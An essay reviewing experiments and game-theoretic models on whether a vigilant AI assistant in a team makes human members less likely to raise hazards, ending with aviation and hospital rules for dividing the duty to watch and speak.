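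In *Every voice has its bright and dark sides*, Lin, Fatimah and colleagues (2025) report an experiment and a study that tracked people's reactions from day to day. Employees who saw a coworker speak up felt inspired, which prompted them to speak up themselves. But those who believe that one person's gain is another's loss became more distressed than others did when a coworker spoke up, and this distress was associated with hurtful behaviour towards others at work.

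A team could easily show both this pattern and the one found in research on open secrets, because the studies addressed different questions. Hussain and colleagues studied what happens to a particular piece of information when others also have it, whereas Ng and colleagues studied whether hearing one suggestion makes a person more willing to offer suggestions in general. When the assistant warns that the backup is old, the engineer who had noticed the same thing has no reason to repeat it, but the newcomer may become more willing to bring up billing. Korte's finding that alarmed remarks didn't prompt more helping concerned a single emergency, so it isn't evidence against contagion from one problem to another.

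It is harder to say whether the contagion would spread from a machine. Of the two beliefs, confidence seems less likely to transfer. A newcomer who sees a junior colleague challenge the lead and come to no harm learns something about her own prospects, but she learns little from seeing an AI do it, since the AI had nothing to lose. The belief that speaking up gets results seems more likely to transfer, because it depends on how the lead responds, not on who gave the warning. If the lead thanks the assistant and orders a new backup within the hour, everyone in the channel learns that she acts on warnings, though they may learn the opposite if she dismisses its posts as noise. An AI that speaks first should therefore encourage people most in teams where the lead visibly acts on what it finds, which would be easy to test.

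Besides setting an example, an assistant could ask quiet people what they know, though this takes some skill. One test case in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues puts an AI model in a team of four that is choosing a restaurant for lunch. One member has a severe shellfish allergy. The colleague who usually books knows that shellfish contaminated one restaurant's kitchen the night before, but he has gone quiet after the others corrected a small mistake of his in front of everyone. He will share the news only if the model addresses the mistake and makes it safe for him to speak, and the model gets two tries. Claude Opus 5.5 failed this test. Because it is a single case with a scripted colleague, it shows that a strong model can miss such a person but doesn't measure how often that would happen.

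### How people talk when an AI joins the group

Experiments with real groups should be able to say whether an AI makes people quieter. The results so far conflict, sometimes within one laboratory.

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. The teams discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes by text. The researchers used software to score how closely each person's messages followed up on what others had written, and questionnaires to measure belonging and status. The AI talked more than anyone and contributed the least new information. People in the teams with an AI were less responsive to one another and felt less like they belonged, and the more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt.

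The consultant Scott Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, accepts the findings within the conditions of the experiment but thinks the title overstates them. The most serious problem he raises is that the teams with an AI had only two people, and two people converse differently from three whether or not a machine is present. The AI was also a small model with one fixed personality. Since the researchers never varied how much it dominated, they can't show that its dominance made the students feel less valued.

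An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, with more than twice as many teams, found no such loss. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) had 179 students spend 20 minutes ranking items that would help them survive on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. Half the 74 teams had three students and half had two students and an AI. On the same kind of software measure, students working with the AI were no less responsive to their teammates than students in all-human teams, and they received about as many responses, possibly because this measure included responses to the AI. Students may have responded as much as before but directed more of their responses to the AI, in which case a measure of responses between people would show a loss where this one showed no change. The two experiments also used different models and tasks.

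Choi and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts is more worrying than their quantitative results. Once students had identified the AI, often by its long, flat messages, they treated it as a "secretary", asking it to keep the list, summarise decisions and confirm whether particular items were important. The researchers concluded that the students reasoned less themselves and deferred to the AI. A team with that habit might also leave warnings to the AI, but the study did not test this because the task gave nobody a hazard to report.

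In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) measured how often and how long teammates spoke. Teams of three flew a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality, with each member controlling one part of its movement. Ten teams consisted of three people. In another 12, two people flew with "Alice", an expert member of the laboratory whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. The teams with Alice spoke less often and for less time, and got through fewer rings.

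Less talk can't fully explain why the teams with a supposed AI teammate flew worse, because the all-human teams also did better in trials that forbade all communication. It is also uncertain whether the supposed AI caused the differences between the teams, because the researchers ran all the human teams first and the "AI" teams afterwards, with new participants, instead of assigning people at random. When they looked separately at the two positions that ordinary participants always filled, only one of four differences in talking was statistically significant. People talked about steering, so a pilot who said less about her thrusters may simply have been concentrating.

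An AI could also change what people talk about without changing how much they talk. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on this. In the first, people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which was instructed to be either empathic or formal. Each person then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer, and the researchers counted how often people reused the AI's distinctive words, beyond those the task itself would have prompted. In the second, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. The researchers measured each team's shared language, when topics came up in conversation, the members' shared understanding of the task, and the team's cohesion, judged partly from pronouns such as "we". The AI affected all of these, even when people didn't trust it or it was no longer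 there.

None of these measures is a count of concerns, but the result suggests that an assistant could silence people for reasons unrelated to responsibility. Its two warnings turn the conversation to backups and column lengths. The newcomer would now have to change the subject to raise the point about billing, which may feel odder the longer the others discuss backups.

Long before AI arrived, groups were poor at bringing out what only one member knew. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member receives some information that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The private information points to the right choice, so the group succeeds only if members share it, but they usually spend their time on what everyone already knew. Studies also find that people keep quiet about open secrets. Both findings can hold because a fact that four people know has four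 chances to come up, even if each person feels less need to mention it. Economists have a game-theoretic model of this trade-off between the number of people who could speak and the willingness of each.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave a hidden profile task to 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams had no AI. Others had a ChatGPT-based member that had either all the relevant information or, like the people, only part of it. The researchers mainly measured whether each team made the correct choice, but also filmed the discussions and surveyed the participants. Teams whose AI had all the information chose correctly more often than teams without AI. Teams whose AI had only part of it did no better than teams without AI, and the researchers describe mistrust and poor use of the AI's contributions. The migration team's assistant also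 has only part of the information, since it has none about the billing run.

### Who speaks, and how safe they feel

An AI that points out hazards has to say unwelcome things, and its manner may affect whether others dare to do the same. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 905 people were put into three-member chat groups for ten minutes. In some groups, one or two members were AI models with a supportive or contrarian manner. Participants then completed questionnaires on psychological safety, and outside raters judged the quality of the discussion. Contrarian AIs lowered both, while supportive ones raised the quality of the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged.

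An AI that keeps pointing out what could go wrong is closer to the contrarian. But Yan and colleagues didn't tell participants that any AI was involved, and participants were poor at detecting it, so most of them probably thought they had met a disagreeable person. People might mind criticism less if they knew it came from a machine.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering the question about speaking up. The researchers formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option from the others. To make the difference in power real, they let the seniors decide at the end whether the junior should get a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In one AI design, the system watched the chat and posted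 a question challenging the majority after every eight messages. In the other, the junior could also send the system private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

These are the juniors' average results, with the ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Measure | No AI | AI challenges the majority | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |
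| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI dissented, the juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, and they talked about as much as before. This counts somewhat against "it will say it", because the one person who disagreed with the majority didn't fall silent when a machine was also arguing against it. It also counts somewhat against contagion, because the junior didn't talk more either. However, the experiment was too small to give strong evidence on either. The estimated change in the number of messages was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error allows for a rise or fall of about a quarter. The researchers also measured talking by counting messages and characters, so a junior who swapped an objection for small talk would have looked the same in the data.

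When the AI relayed their views, juniors typed more, though the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also felt less safe. Interviews suggest this was because they watched the group dismiss their opinions, since seniors found the AI's posts easy to disregard ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", one said). A team may therefore take a warning less seriously when it comes through an AI. This is a reason for the newcomer to post about the billing run herself instead of asking the assistant to add it to its list.

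A smaller study had more encouraging results for relaying. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people wearing headsets in the same room. A participant privately picks a point she wants to make, and a virtual character seated at the table says it aloud without naming her. Half of the 16 participants reported using it for something they hadn't said themselves, compared with three of the 16 for an anonymous text board. The researchers observed three occasions on which the character's remark led to a longer exchange among the group, and none after posts on the board. For these people "it will say it" was true, and did no harm, because they had told the system what to say. The newcomer on the migration team would be relying on an assistant that she had told nothing.

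Even an AI's voice can affect who takes part, and the same AI doing the same job can affect team members differently. Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang and Andrea Stevenson Won assigned about 180 people to groups of three that contained either one woman or one man. An on-screen agent with a male or female voice read out instructions, kept time and contributed an idea, while Hwang fed it lines from ChatGPT. Hwang and Won used the chat logs to count how often people offered ideas or arguments. DiPietro reports in *Working Alongside an AI 'Teammate' Encourages Participation from Women* that women who were outnumbered by men took part more when the agent had a female voice. Men who were outnumbered talked more with a male-sounding agent but were less focused on the task. The study compared one voice with another, so we don't know whether people would have said more or less without an agent.

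All these experiments were short, and first impressions of an AI colleague may not hold over months. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams through five weeks of short sessions with an AI that joined their chats unprompted. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement, and in eight it invited quiet members to contribute. After each session, the students rated how well their team had combined ideas, built on one another's contributions and dealt with disagreement. Teams with the inviting AI gave themselves lower ratings than the other teams in the first week but higher ratings by the end, even though students rated that AI as less helpful in every session. The study had only 17 teams and no group without an AI, and the ratings came from a rough three-question scale. Still, the reversal is a reason not to conclude much from a single 18-minute chat.

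### The experiment nobody has run

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how many concerns people raise in teams with a vigilant AI and in similar teams without one. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) recorded speaking up among 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in a simulation. In the higher-performing teams, people who drew more information from an AI also spoke up more, while in all teams, drawing information from colleagues was associated with less speaking up. But every team had the AI, and good teams may simply be better at both consulting an AI and speaking up. *From doubt to trust* examines how an AI that voices safety concerns affects employees' trust in it, but not whether employees keep voicing concerns of their own.

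The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Teams of four could review a plan in a group chat after each member receives a private briefing, as in a hidden profile task. Two facts in each briefing would reveal hazards that appear nowhere in the shared files. Silence has been difficult to study because someone who gives no warning may never have looked for the hazard, but here the researchers would know that each person had the information. The AI would not have it, so it could not make anyone's silence harmless by giving the warning first.

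An experiment could compare teams that have no AI with teams that have one everyone expects to flag hazards. A third set should have an AI that talks as much but only takes notes, because researchers might otherwise mistake the effect of a crowded chat for that of a lookout. A fourth could have a human lookout, to show whether the AI itself matters or only the role. Every team should have four ordinary members, so that differences in their number don't affect the results. The main result would be the share of private hazards that people raise. Afterwards, members would report in a confidential questionnaire how serious each hazard had seemed and whose job it was to mention it.

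People might stay quiet about a hazard because they expect the AI to mention it, or because they assume it must be fine if the AI hasn't. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having the AI announce, halfway through the discussion, that it has finished its review and list what it found. If people were waiting for the AI to mention the hazard, they should hold back before the announcement and speak up once they see that the hazard isn't on the list. If they take the AI's silence as reassurance, they should give fewer warnings after the announcement and rate the unlisted hazards as less serious.

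The experiment would have to be slightly larger than most of those so far. Suppose people raise 60% of their private hazards without an AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. They would need about 170 hazards per condition if every decision to speak were independent. But teammates influence one another. With eight hazards per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates' decisions, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.7, to about 290 hazards or 36 teams per condition, compared with the 37 that Choi and colleagues had.

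An easier first step may be to use existing recordings. Zercher and colleagues filmed teams with and without an AI, in a task where each person held information that the others lacked. Someone could count how much of that information people mentioned in each kind of team. The AI supplied information rather than watching for hazards, so the count would not settle the question. But if people mentioned much less in the teams with an AI, that would be a reason to run the full experiment soon.

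That experiment would probably need more than one session. People who have just met an assistant have no record of correct warnings to rely on, and the reliance that Skitka and others found with automated aids grew out of using them. The same teams should return over several weeks to work with an AI that is always right about the hazards in the files before the researchers count what people say about the hazards it can't see.

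## Whether the team as a whole catches more or less

Arithmetic mostly determines whether a team catches less when its members watch and speak less. The numbers come from staged emergencies, street videos and games played for money, nearly all with groups of people. Only the circuit-board experiment provides figures for a person working with a machine.

### Many people who each do less

If n people check independently and each catches a share p of the hazards, they all miss a given hazard with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so together they catch a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

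The 1968 seizure experiment is famous for finding that each person was less likely to report the seizure when others were listening, but the formula suggests that the victim was about as well off with five listeners as with one. A student listening alone had an 85% chance of reporting the seizure in time. With two listeners who each report 62% of the time, the chance of at least one report is 86%. With five who each report 31% of the time, it is 84%. If five listeners had each reported 85% of the time, at least one report would have been almost certain, so the students' reluctance cancelled the benefit of the extra listeners. The figure for five is rough because the 31% is four students out of 13. One student more or fewer would have moved the group's figure to 91% or 73%.

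Help did come later when there were five listeners. Darley and Latané made the same calculation for each moment of the seizure. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, compared with 0% for a victim with five. After the first minute, the chance was high in every group. A minute's delay matters a great deal to someone who is choking, but the migration team can wait from Thursday to Friday for a warning without losing anything, as long as someone gives it before Saturday night.

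Surveillance footage suggests that victims of real conflicts usually get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 90.9% of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and just under four stepped in, so most did nothing. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%.

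The footage can't show whether each person held back because others were there, since nobody filmed the same people alone. Philpot and colleagues also counted even a calming gesture as intervening, although they would have missed any spoken attempts because the videos had no sound. The bystander effect should also be weaker in a street fight, which is obvious and dangerous, than with a gap in a migration plan.

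Whether a group does better than one person seems to depend on how willing people are to act alone. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, reanalysed 80 of the bystander studies that Fischer and colleagues had pooled. A victim was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of them, and from one person alone in 32. Groups tended to do better when fewer than about 80% of people helped when alone, because the extra people more than made up for each person being less likely to help. Above that rate, groups tended to do worse, because there was little room for improvement and each member had good reason to expect that someone else would act.

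Part of that pattern is an artefact, as Campos-Mercade points out, because a study that overestimates how often people help alone will make groups look worse by comparison. A laboratory experiment with 378 people avoided this problem. Each person could pay €3 so that a recipient would get €5, and one payment was enough. When everyone in a pool had paid when alone, the recipient was 18 percentage points less likely to get the money from two of them than from one. When only one person in six had paid when alone, the recipient was 19 points more likely to get it from two. One person and two were equally likely to provide the money when about five in six had paid alone, which is close to the 80% who helped alone in the older studies. In the seizure experiment, 85% of students helped when alone, which fits with the victim being almost equally likely to get help from one, two or five listeners.

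For the migration team, this rule has different implications for finding a hazard and for reporting it. Few engineers would spot the missing billing run on their own, so more readers should help even if each reads less carefully. But most engineers who spot it would probably report it if they were alone, so when several have spotted it, the presence of the others may make a report less likely.

### How good the AI has to be

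Suppose that a person working alone catches a share p of the hazards. She then starts working with an AI that catches a share a, and because she relaxes she finds only a share p′ of the ones it misses. Together they miss (1 − a)(1 − p′) of all hazards. That is an improvement on the 1 − p she missed alone whenever

a > (p − p′)/(1 − p′)

In the circuit-board experiment, students working alone found 84% of the defects that the robot Panda left unmarked, while students working with Panda found 66%. At those rates, the robot has to catch about 53% of defects for the pair to do as well as a person alone. Panda marked 95%, which reduces the share of missed defects from 16% to under 2%. Even if the students had stopped looking, the pair would have missed about 5% of defects instead of 16%.

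*Lean back or lean in?* warns that loafing could prevent the improvement that a second inspection is supposed to bring, but by its own figures, loafing removed only a small part of that improvement. Had Panda's partners stayed as alert as the students working alone, about 0.8% of defects would have got through instead of 1.7%. An aircraft maker, or anyone else who cares about the last fraction of a percent, should worry about that doubling, but the robot would still be worth buying for a maker of cheap radios.

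However, the experiment makes the robot look more helpful than a real one would probably be. Students working alone found about 80% of all the defects, so the defects that the researchers had Panda miss were no harder for people than the rest. A real robot would probably miss faint or unusual defects, which people also find difficult, and then p′ would be lower even among people who had not relaxed at all.

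The AI has to be better on a larger team, because it relaxes everyone at once. If each of n people goes from catching a share p of hazards to a share p′, the team catches more overall only if the AI's own catch rate a satisfies a > 1 − [(1 − p)/(1 − p′)]ⁿ. When one engineer's catch rate falls from 30% to 15%, an AI that catches 18% of hazards makes up for it. If all four engineers on a team relax that much, the AI has to catch about 54%.

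### Hazards outside the AI's reach

All the defects on the circuit boards were in view of the robot's camera. In an office, the AI will have no access to some share h of the hazards, such as those in another team's software, a supplier's plans or a conversation at lunch. The AI catches none of those, so its catch rate over all hazards is a(1 − h), and that rate has to exceed the threshold.

In the circuit-board figures, the person alone catches 84% of hazards. With an AI that catches 95% of the hazards within its reach, the team catches about 98% of those hazards and 66% of the rest. The team therefore catches more than the person alone as long as h, the share of hazards outside the AI's reach, is below about 44%.

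The limit is much lower if the hazards outside the AI's reach do more damage than ordinary ones. If each does three times as much damage, the team is worse off once they make up 21% of the total, and at ten times the damage the limit falls to 7%. These hazards may well be worse than average, because trouble that crosses from one team's system into another's often goes unnoticed for longer. For example, missing charges could pile up for weeks before a customer or an auditor asked about them.

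A lead who judges the assistant by the hazards recorded in the team's own files will measure a rather than a(1 − h), and will find it excellent. To estimate h, she would have to review past incidents and judge how many of them anyone could have predicted from those files.

The calculation assumes that people relax as much about hazards the AI can't see as about those it can, but they don't have to. If the newcomer understood that the assistant had no access to billing and kept checking it as carefully as before, the team would lose nothing outside the AI's reach and keep all its gains within it. The loss comes from people extending their trust in the AI from areas where it is justified to areas where it isn't.

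### When everyone misses the same thing

The redundancy formula multiplies the checkers' miss rates, which is correct only if one checker's misses are unrelated to another's. If a person and an AI each miss 20% of hazards independently, 4% of hazards get past both, but if they miss the same hazards, the full 20% still get through.

Partial overlap is nearly as costly. When two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

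m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two checkers each miss 20% of hazards, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 4% to 8.8%. An AI that caught only 56% of hazards would do equally well alongside the same person if its misses were unrelated to theirs. A team that compares two assistants by average accuracy could therefore easily pick the wrong one, and should ask instead which one finds the hazards its engineers overlook. The AI and a person can't jointly miss more than the AI misses alone, so accuracy does limit their joint misses, but that limit is of little use when the AI's tested accuracy leaves out hazards the AI has no way to detect.

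An AI can also cause the engineers to miss the same hazards. If all four read its summary instead of the plan, they all miss whatever the summary leaves out. Each engineer might still catch as many hazards as before on average, while the team catches fewer. Skitka's two-person crews may be an example. They relied on one automated aid and missed the events it didn't announce as often as people flying alone did.

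Engineers call a single cause that defeats several safeguards a common-mode failure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner whose three sets of hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Norman expands on Scott Sagan's paper about guarding nuclear sites, which lists common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation as ways redundancy backfires.

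More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the reviewers shirked. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because if each of 100 reviewers had an independent 3% chance of noticing the switches, there would be a 95% chance that at least one noticed. It seems likelier that they shared a blind spot, perhaps because they all worked from the same documents.

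Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because a safeguard exists, which raises the number of hazards without changing the catch rate. If an assistant lifts a team's catch rate from 76% to 90%, but the team starts attempting migrations with three times as many hazards, the team will still miss more hazards than before.

### When several people have noticed

So far the formulas have treated catching as one step. Now suppose three of the four engineers have noticed the billing program, and each is deciding whether to be the one who brings it up. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the game that fits this situation and links it to the diffusion of responsibility in Darley and Latané's experiments.

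If at least one person gives a warning, everyone gains b. Each person who gives one loses c, which is smaller than b. Someone who speaks therefore gets b − c for certain, while someone who stays silent gets b if anybody else speaks and nothing otherwise. If each of the n people independently stays silent with probability q, silence is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average.

If speaking were the better choice, everyone would do it, and any of them could save the cost by keeping quiet. If silence were better, nobody would speak, and any of them would gain by speaking. So when all of them behave alike, the two choices have to be worth the same, which gives

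q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

When the burden of speaking up is a tenth of the benefit of a warning, a person who is alone always speaks. With two people, each stays silent 10% of the time and both do 1% of the time. With three, each stays silent 32% of the time and all three do 3.2% of the time. With ten, nobody speaks 7.7% of the time. In this model, adding people makes each person so much more reluctant to speak that the whole group is more likely to stay silent.

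### Adding an AI that usually speaks

The model extends easily to a team with an AI that posts a warning with a known probability a. What follows is a derivation from the model, not an experimental result. It assumes that:

- all n people have noticed the hazard and know that the others have;
- they have the same costs and benefits and care about nothing else, such as a sense of duty;
- they decide once, at the same time, without consulting one another;
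- one warning is enough, whether a person or the AI gives it;
- they know a, and the AI's decision doesn't depend on theirs.

Silence now pays off if another person or the AI speaks, so it is worth b[1 − (1 − a)qⁿ⁻¹]. Setting that equal to b − c gives

q = [c/(b(1 − a))]^(1/(n − 1))

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The hazard goes entirely without a warning with probability (1 − a)qⁿ. For three people and a cost of a tenth of the benefit, the results are:

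| Chance that the AI warns | Each person stays silent | All three people stay silent | Nobody warns, AI included |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 45% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 71% | 35% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

An AI that warns 80% of the time more than doubles the chance that nobody warns, because people cut back their own warnings by more than the AI makes up for. The team does better than it would without an AI only if the AI warns at least 97% of the time, a much higher threshold than the 53% for the circuit boards. The students checking circuit boards relaxed out of habit and lost some accuracy, whereas people here calculate exactly how much they can leave to the AI.

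Up to a = 90%, the three engineers are no worse off than without the AI. Each can still expect b − c, because the effort they save balances the warnings they lose. People outside the game, such as the company's customers, are worse off because they get fewer warnings and save no effort.

The column for all three people applies to the billing program. The assistant has no access to the billing system, but if the engineers believe it is 80% likely to raise the hazard, there is a 35% chance that nobody gives a warning. If they believe it is at least 90% likely to do so, nobody ever gives one.

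### How people actually play

People in experiments volunteer more than the model predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play once, in groups of three to about 100, for a benefit of €10 each. When volunteering cost €5, the model predicted that 30% would volunteer in groups of three and fewer than 1% in the largest group. The actual shares were 31% and 21%. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer, but every group of 15 or more had at least one.

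Groups also tend to succeed more often as they grow, although the model predicts the opposite. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, yet fewer of those groups ended up with no volunteer. They attribute this to an element of chance in people's decisions. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) likewise reports that the literature supports the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but usually not the prediction that larger groups fail more. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar pattern in a game about giving, in which each person was less likely to give when others could, but recipients ended up with more.

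Differences between people may explain much of this. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, had people choose how long to wait before helping someone who lost a point every second. When participants were the only potential helper, 61% helped at once, compared with 18% when there were two potential helpers and 11% when there were four. Most of the others waited, apparently hoping that somebody else would help. Yet victims got help in 75% of cases with one potential helper, 93% with two and 98% with four. About 30% of the participants never helped in any round. A victim whose only potential helper was one of them got no help, but groups of four rarely consisted entirely of such people.

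The table above therefore probably overstates the danger. A single engineer who always speaks up, whatever she expects of the assistant, would remove it. But Campos-Mercade's experiment with the €3 payments supports the mechanism behind the table. People who had paid when alone were told how many others in their pool had done the same. In groups of two, 69% of them paid when told that few others had paid alone, and 52% when told that most had. In groups of three, the figures were 60% and 40%. Believing that a partner is likely to act makes people less likely to act, and an assistant with a good record should inspire that belief more strongly than a stranger would.

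Whether people treat an AI partner this way is less certain. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), 236 people played a repeated game in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers told some participants that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. People cooperated about as much under either label and responded mainly to how the group behaved. That is some reason to apply the same model to an AI, but every contribution counted in that game, so nobody could rely on one player to do the whole job.

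### Naming one person, or seeing that the AI is silent

The problem in the volunteer's dilemma is that each of the three people has to guess whether the others will speak. If everyone expects a particular engineer to speak, the other two can stay silent and avoid c, and she will speak because she prefers b − c to the zero she would get if nobody did. The team is then certain to get a warning, provided she noticed the hazard.

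People tend to settle on an obvious volunteer when their costs of volunteering differ greatly. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave 301 students a benefit of 100 points and varied the cost of volunteering. When both players in a pair faced a cost of 50, 39% held back, so a random pair would have had no volunteer 15% of the time. When one player faced a cost of 10 and the other 50, 5% of the lower-cost players and 81% of the higher-cost players held back, so about 4% of such pairs would have had no volunteer. A small difference was not enough in groups of five, where 70% of players with a cost of 40 held back when the other four faced a cost of 50.

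Posting a message takes an AI almost no effort, so it is the obvious volunteer in any team it joins. The others do little harm by leaving it to report the hazards it can see. But it can't see the problem with the billing program, so if everyone else waited for it to speak up, no one would report that problem.

Naming a person doesn't entirely solve this, because she can still leave the job to the AI. Silence is worth ab to her, so with the costs above she speaks only if she thinks the AI has less than a 90% chance of warning. Blame could change her decision. If she expects to lose an additional d when neither she nor the AI mentions a hazard, she speaks when (1 − a)(b + d) is greater than c. With an AI that warns 95% of the time, the blame has to matter to her more than the hazard itself. At 99%, it has to matter more than nine times as much.

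Letting everyone see that the AI hasn't flagged a hazard changes the result more. Suppose the assistant posts its list, billing isn't on it, and the three engineers decide whether to speak up only after reading it. They can no longer hope that the assistant will flag the problem, so they are in the same game as a team without an AI, and all three stay silent 3.2% of the time. For hazards that the assistant catches 80% of the time, the chance of no warning falls from 7.1% to 0.6%.

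That improvement depends on the engineers still believing that the problem is real. If they take the assistant's silence as reassurance, a warning seems worth less to them. Suppose each of them thinks there is a 50% chance that the billing run matters, and that a warning is worth ten times the effort of writing it if it does. The warning is then worth five times the effort on average, and nobody speaks 9% of the time. If the assistant's silence lowers their estimate to 17%, nobody speaks 46% of the time. If it lowers their estimate below 10%, even an engineer who alone noticed the problem would decide that the warning wasn't worth writing.

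## Dividing the duty to watch and speak between people and an AI

A team can avoid the volunteer's dilemma by agreeing in advance who will speak. Airlines and hospitals have had such rules for decades, and some also assign the duty to watch. The rules were written for people and, in the cockpit, for automation that doesn't converse. Regulators and safety specialists based them on lessons from accidents, which are weaker evidence than experiments, but crews and nurses have used them for far longer than anyone has worked with an AI assistant.

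### Two pilots and one flight path

On a two-pilot airliner, one pilot is always the "pilot flying" and the other the "pilot monitoring". The monitoring role used to be called "pilot not flying". According to a committee advising the US Federal Aviation Administration, guidance from 2003 recommended the new name because it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) makes the pilot flying responsible for managing the flight path. The pilot monitoring watches it, calls out any deviation and intervenes if necessary. The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on, and has to hand over control before starting anything distracting. One pilot assigns the role aloud and the other accepts it aloud, with a short summary of the aircraft's state.

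The 2017 list of duties assigns watching to the pilot monitoring, although a later passage makes both pilots responsible for it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) removes the ambiguity by listing it as a duty of both pilots. At airlines that follow it, one pilot therefore has watching as the main job, and the other must also keep watching.

Under the guidance, airlines should specify what a pilot says about a deviation, when, and how forcefully. In one example, an aircraft is slightly above its descent path and the pilot monitoring calls "one dot high". The pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the path. If two challenges in a row get no response, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around" and abandons the landing. Both pilots remain responsible after a warning, because the one who gave it has to check that the other makes the correction. The crew of the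 United jet that ran out of fuel near Portland had mentioned the fuel, but a rule like this would also have required whoever mentioned it to make sure the crew acted on it.

The FAA also warns that a policy covering only the use of automation can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the automation. It wants crews to make "reasonableness checks", comparing a system's output with a rough figure they already have in mind. The migration team could do the same. If the server engineer expects about ten programs to use an order database and the plan lists six, he has reason to look for the other four, which he would not discover by checking the six entries one by one.

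Both documents are advisory, but a federal regulation in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* makes part of this compulsory. A pilot seated at the controls but not flying must carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

A badly designed rule about when to speak can also distract people from watching. One airline required an announcement to passengers whenever an aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. According to the FAA, this occupied one pilot just when new altitude clearances were likely, and the airline dropped the requirement. Requiring engineers to acknowledge every trivial message from an AI assistant could distract them in the same way.

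### Challenging a colleague twice

Hospitals borrowed the two challenges from aviation. TeamSTEPPS, a training programme for healthcare teams from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), teaches them as the two-challenge rule. Under AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, someone whose concern gets no response must voice it at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they must take stronger action, going to a supervisor and then higher if necessary, and tell the whole team that they have done so. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern. Anyone may "stop the line", halting work until the team has dealt with a serious safety problem.

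In AHRQ's example, Mrs Peters has just had a tooth out, and a nurse has told Judy, the aide looking after her, that she needs soft food. A dietary aide brings an ordinary meal. Judy objects, and he replies that the menu card is marked "regular diet". She explains about the tooth, and he takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. The card was out of date, and only someone who had spoken to the nurse could know that. The newcomer on the migration team is in much the same position, since she knows something from elsewhere that the plan gets wrong.

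The rule doesn't cover who should have been watching. It applies once somebody has a concern, so it strengthens only the last step between a hazard and a warning. It requires whoever speaks first to keep going, but it does little to decide who that will be and doesn't settle what a second person with the same concern should do. AHRQ's *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion* tells staff to speak up for the patient even when their view is unpopular or questions authority, but two nurses who have both noticed the wrong tray could still each leave it to the other.

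AHRQ advises using the two-challenge rule only when the risk of harm is high. For the migration team, that would include missing charges but not an awkward column name.

### Checking a medicine separately

The independent double check specifies more precisely who must check what. Under *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), both people must check the same parts of a task, and neither may skip a check because the other has done it.

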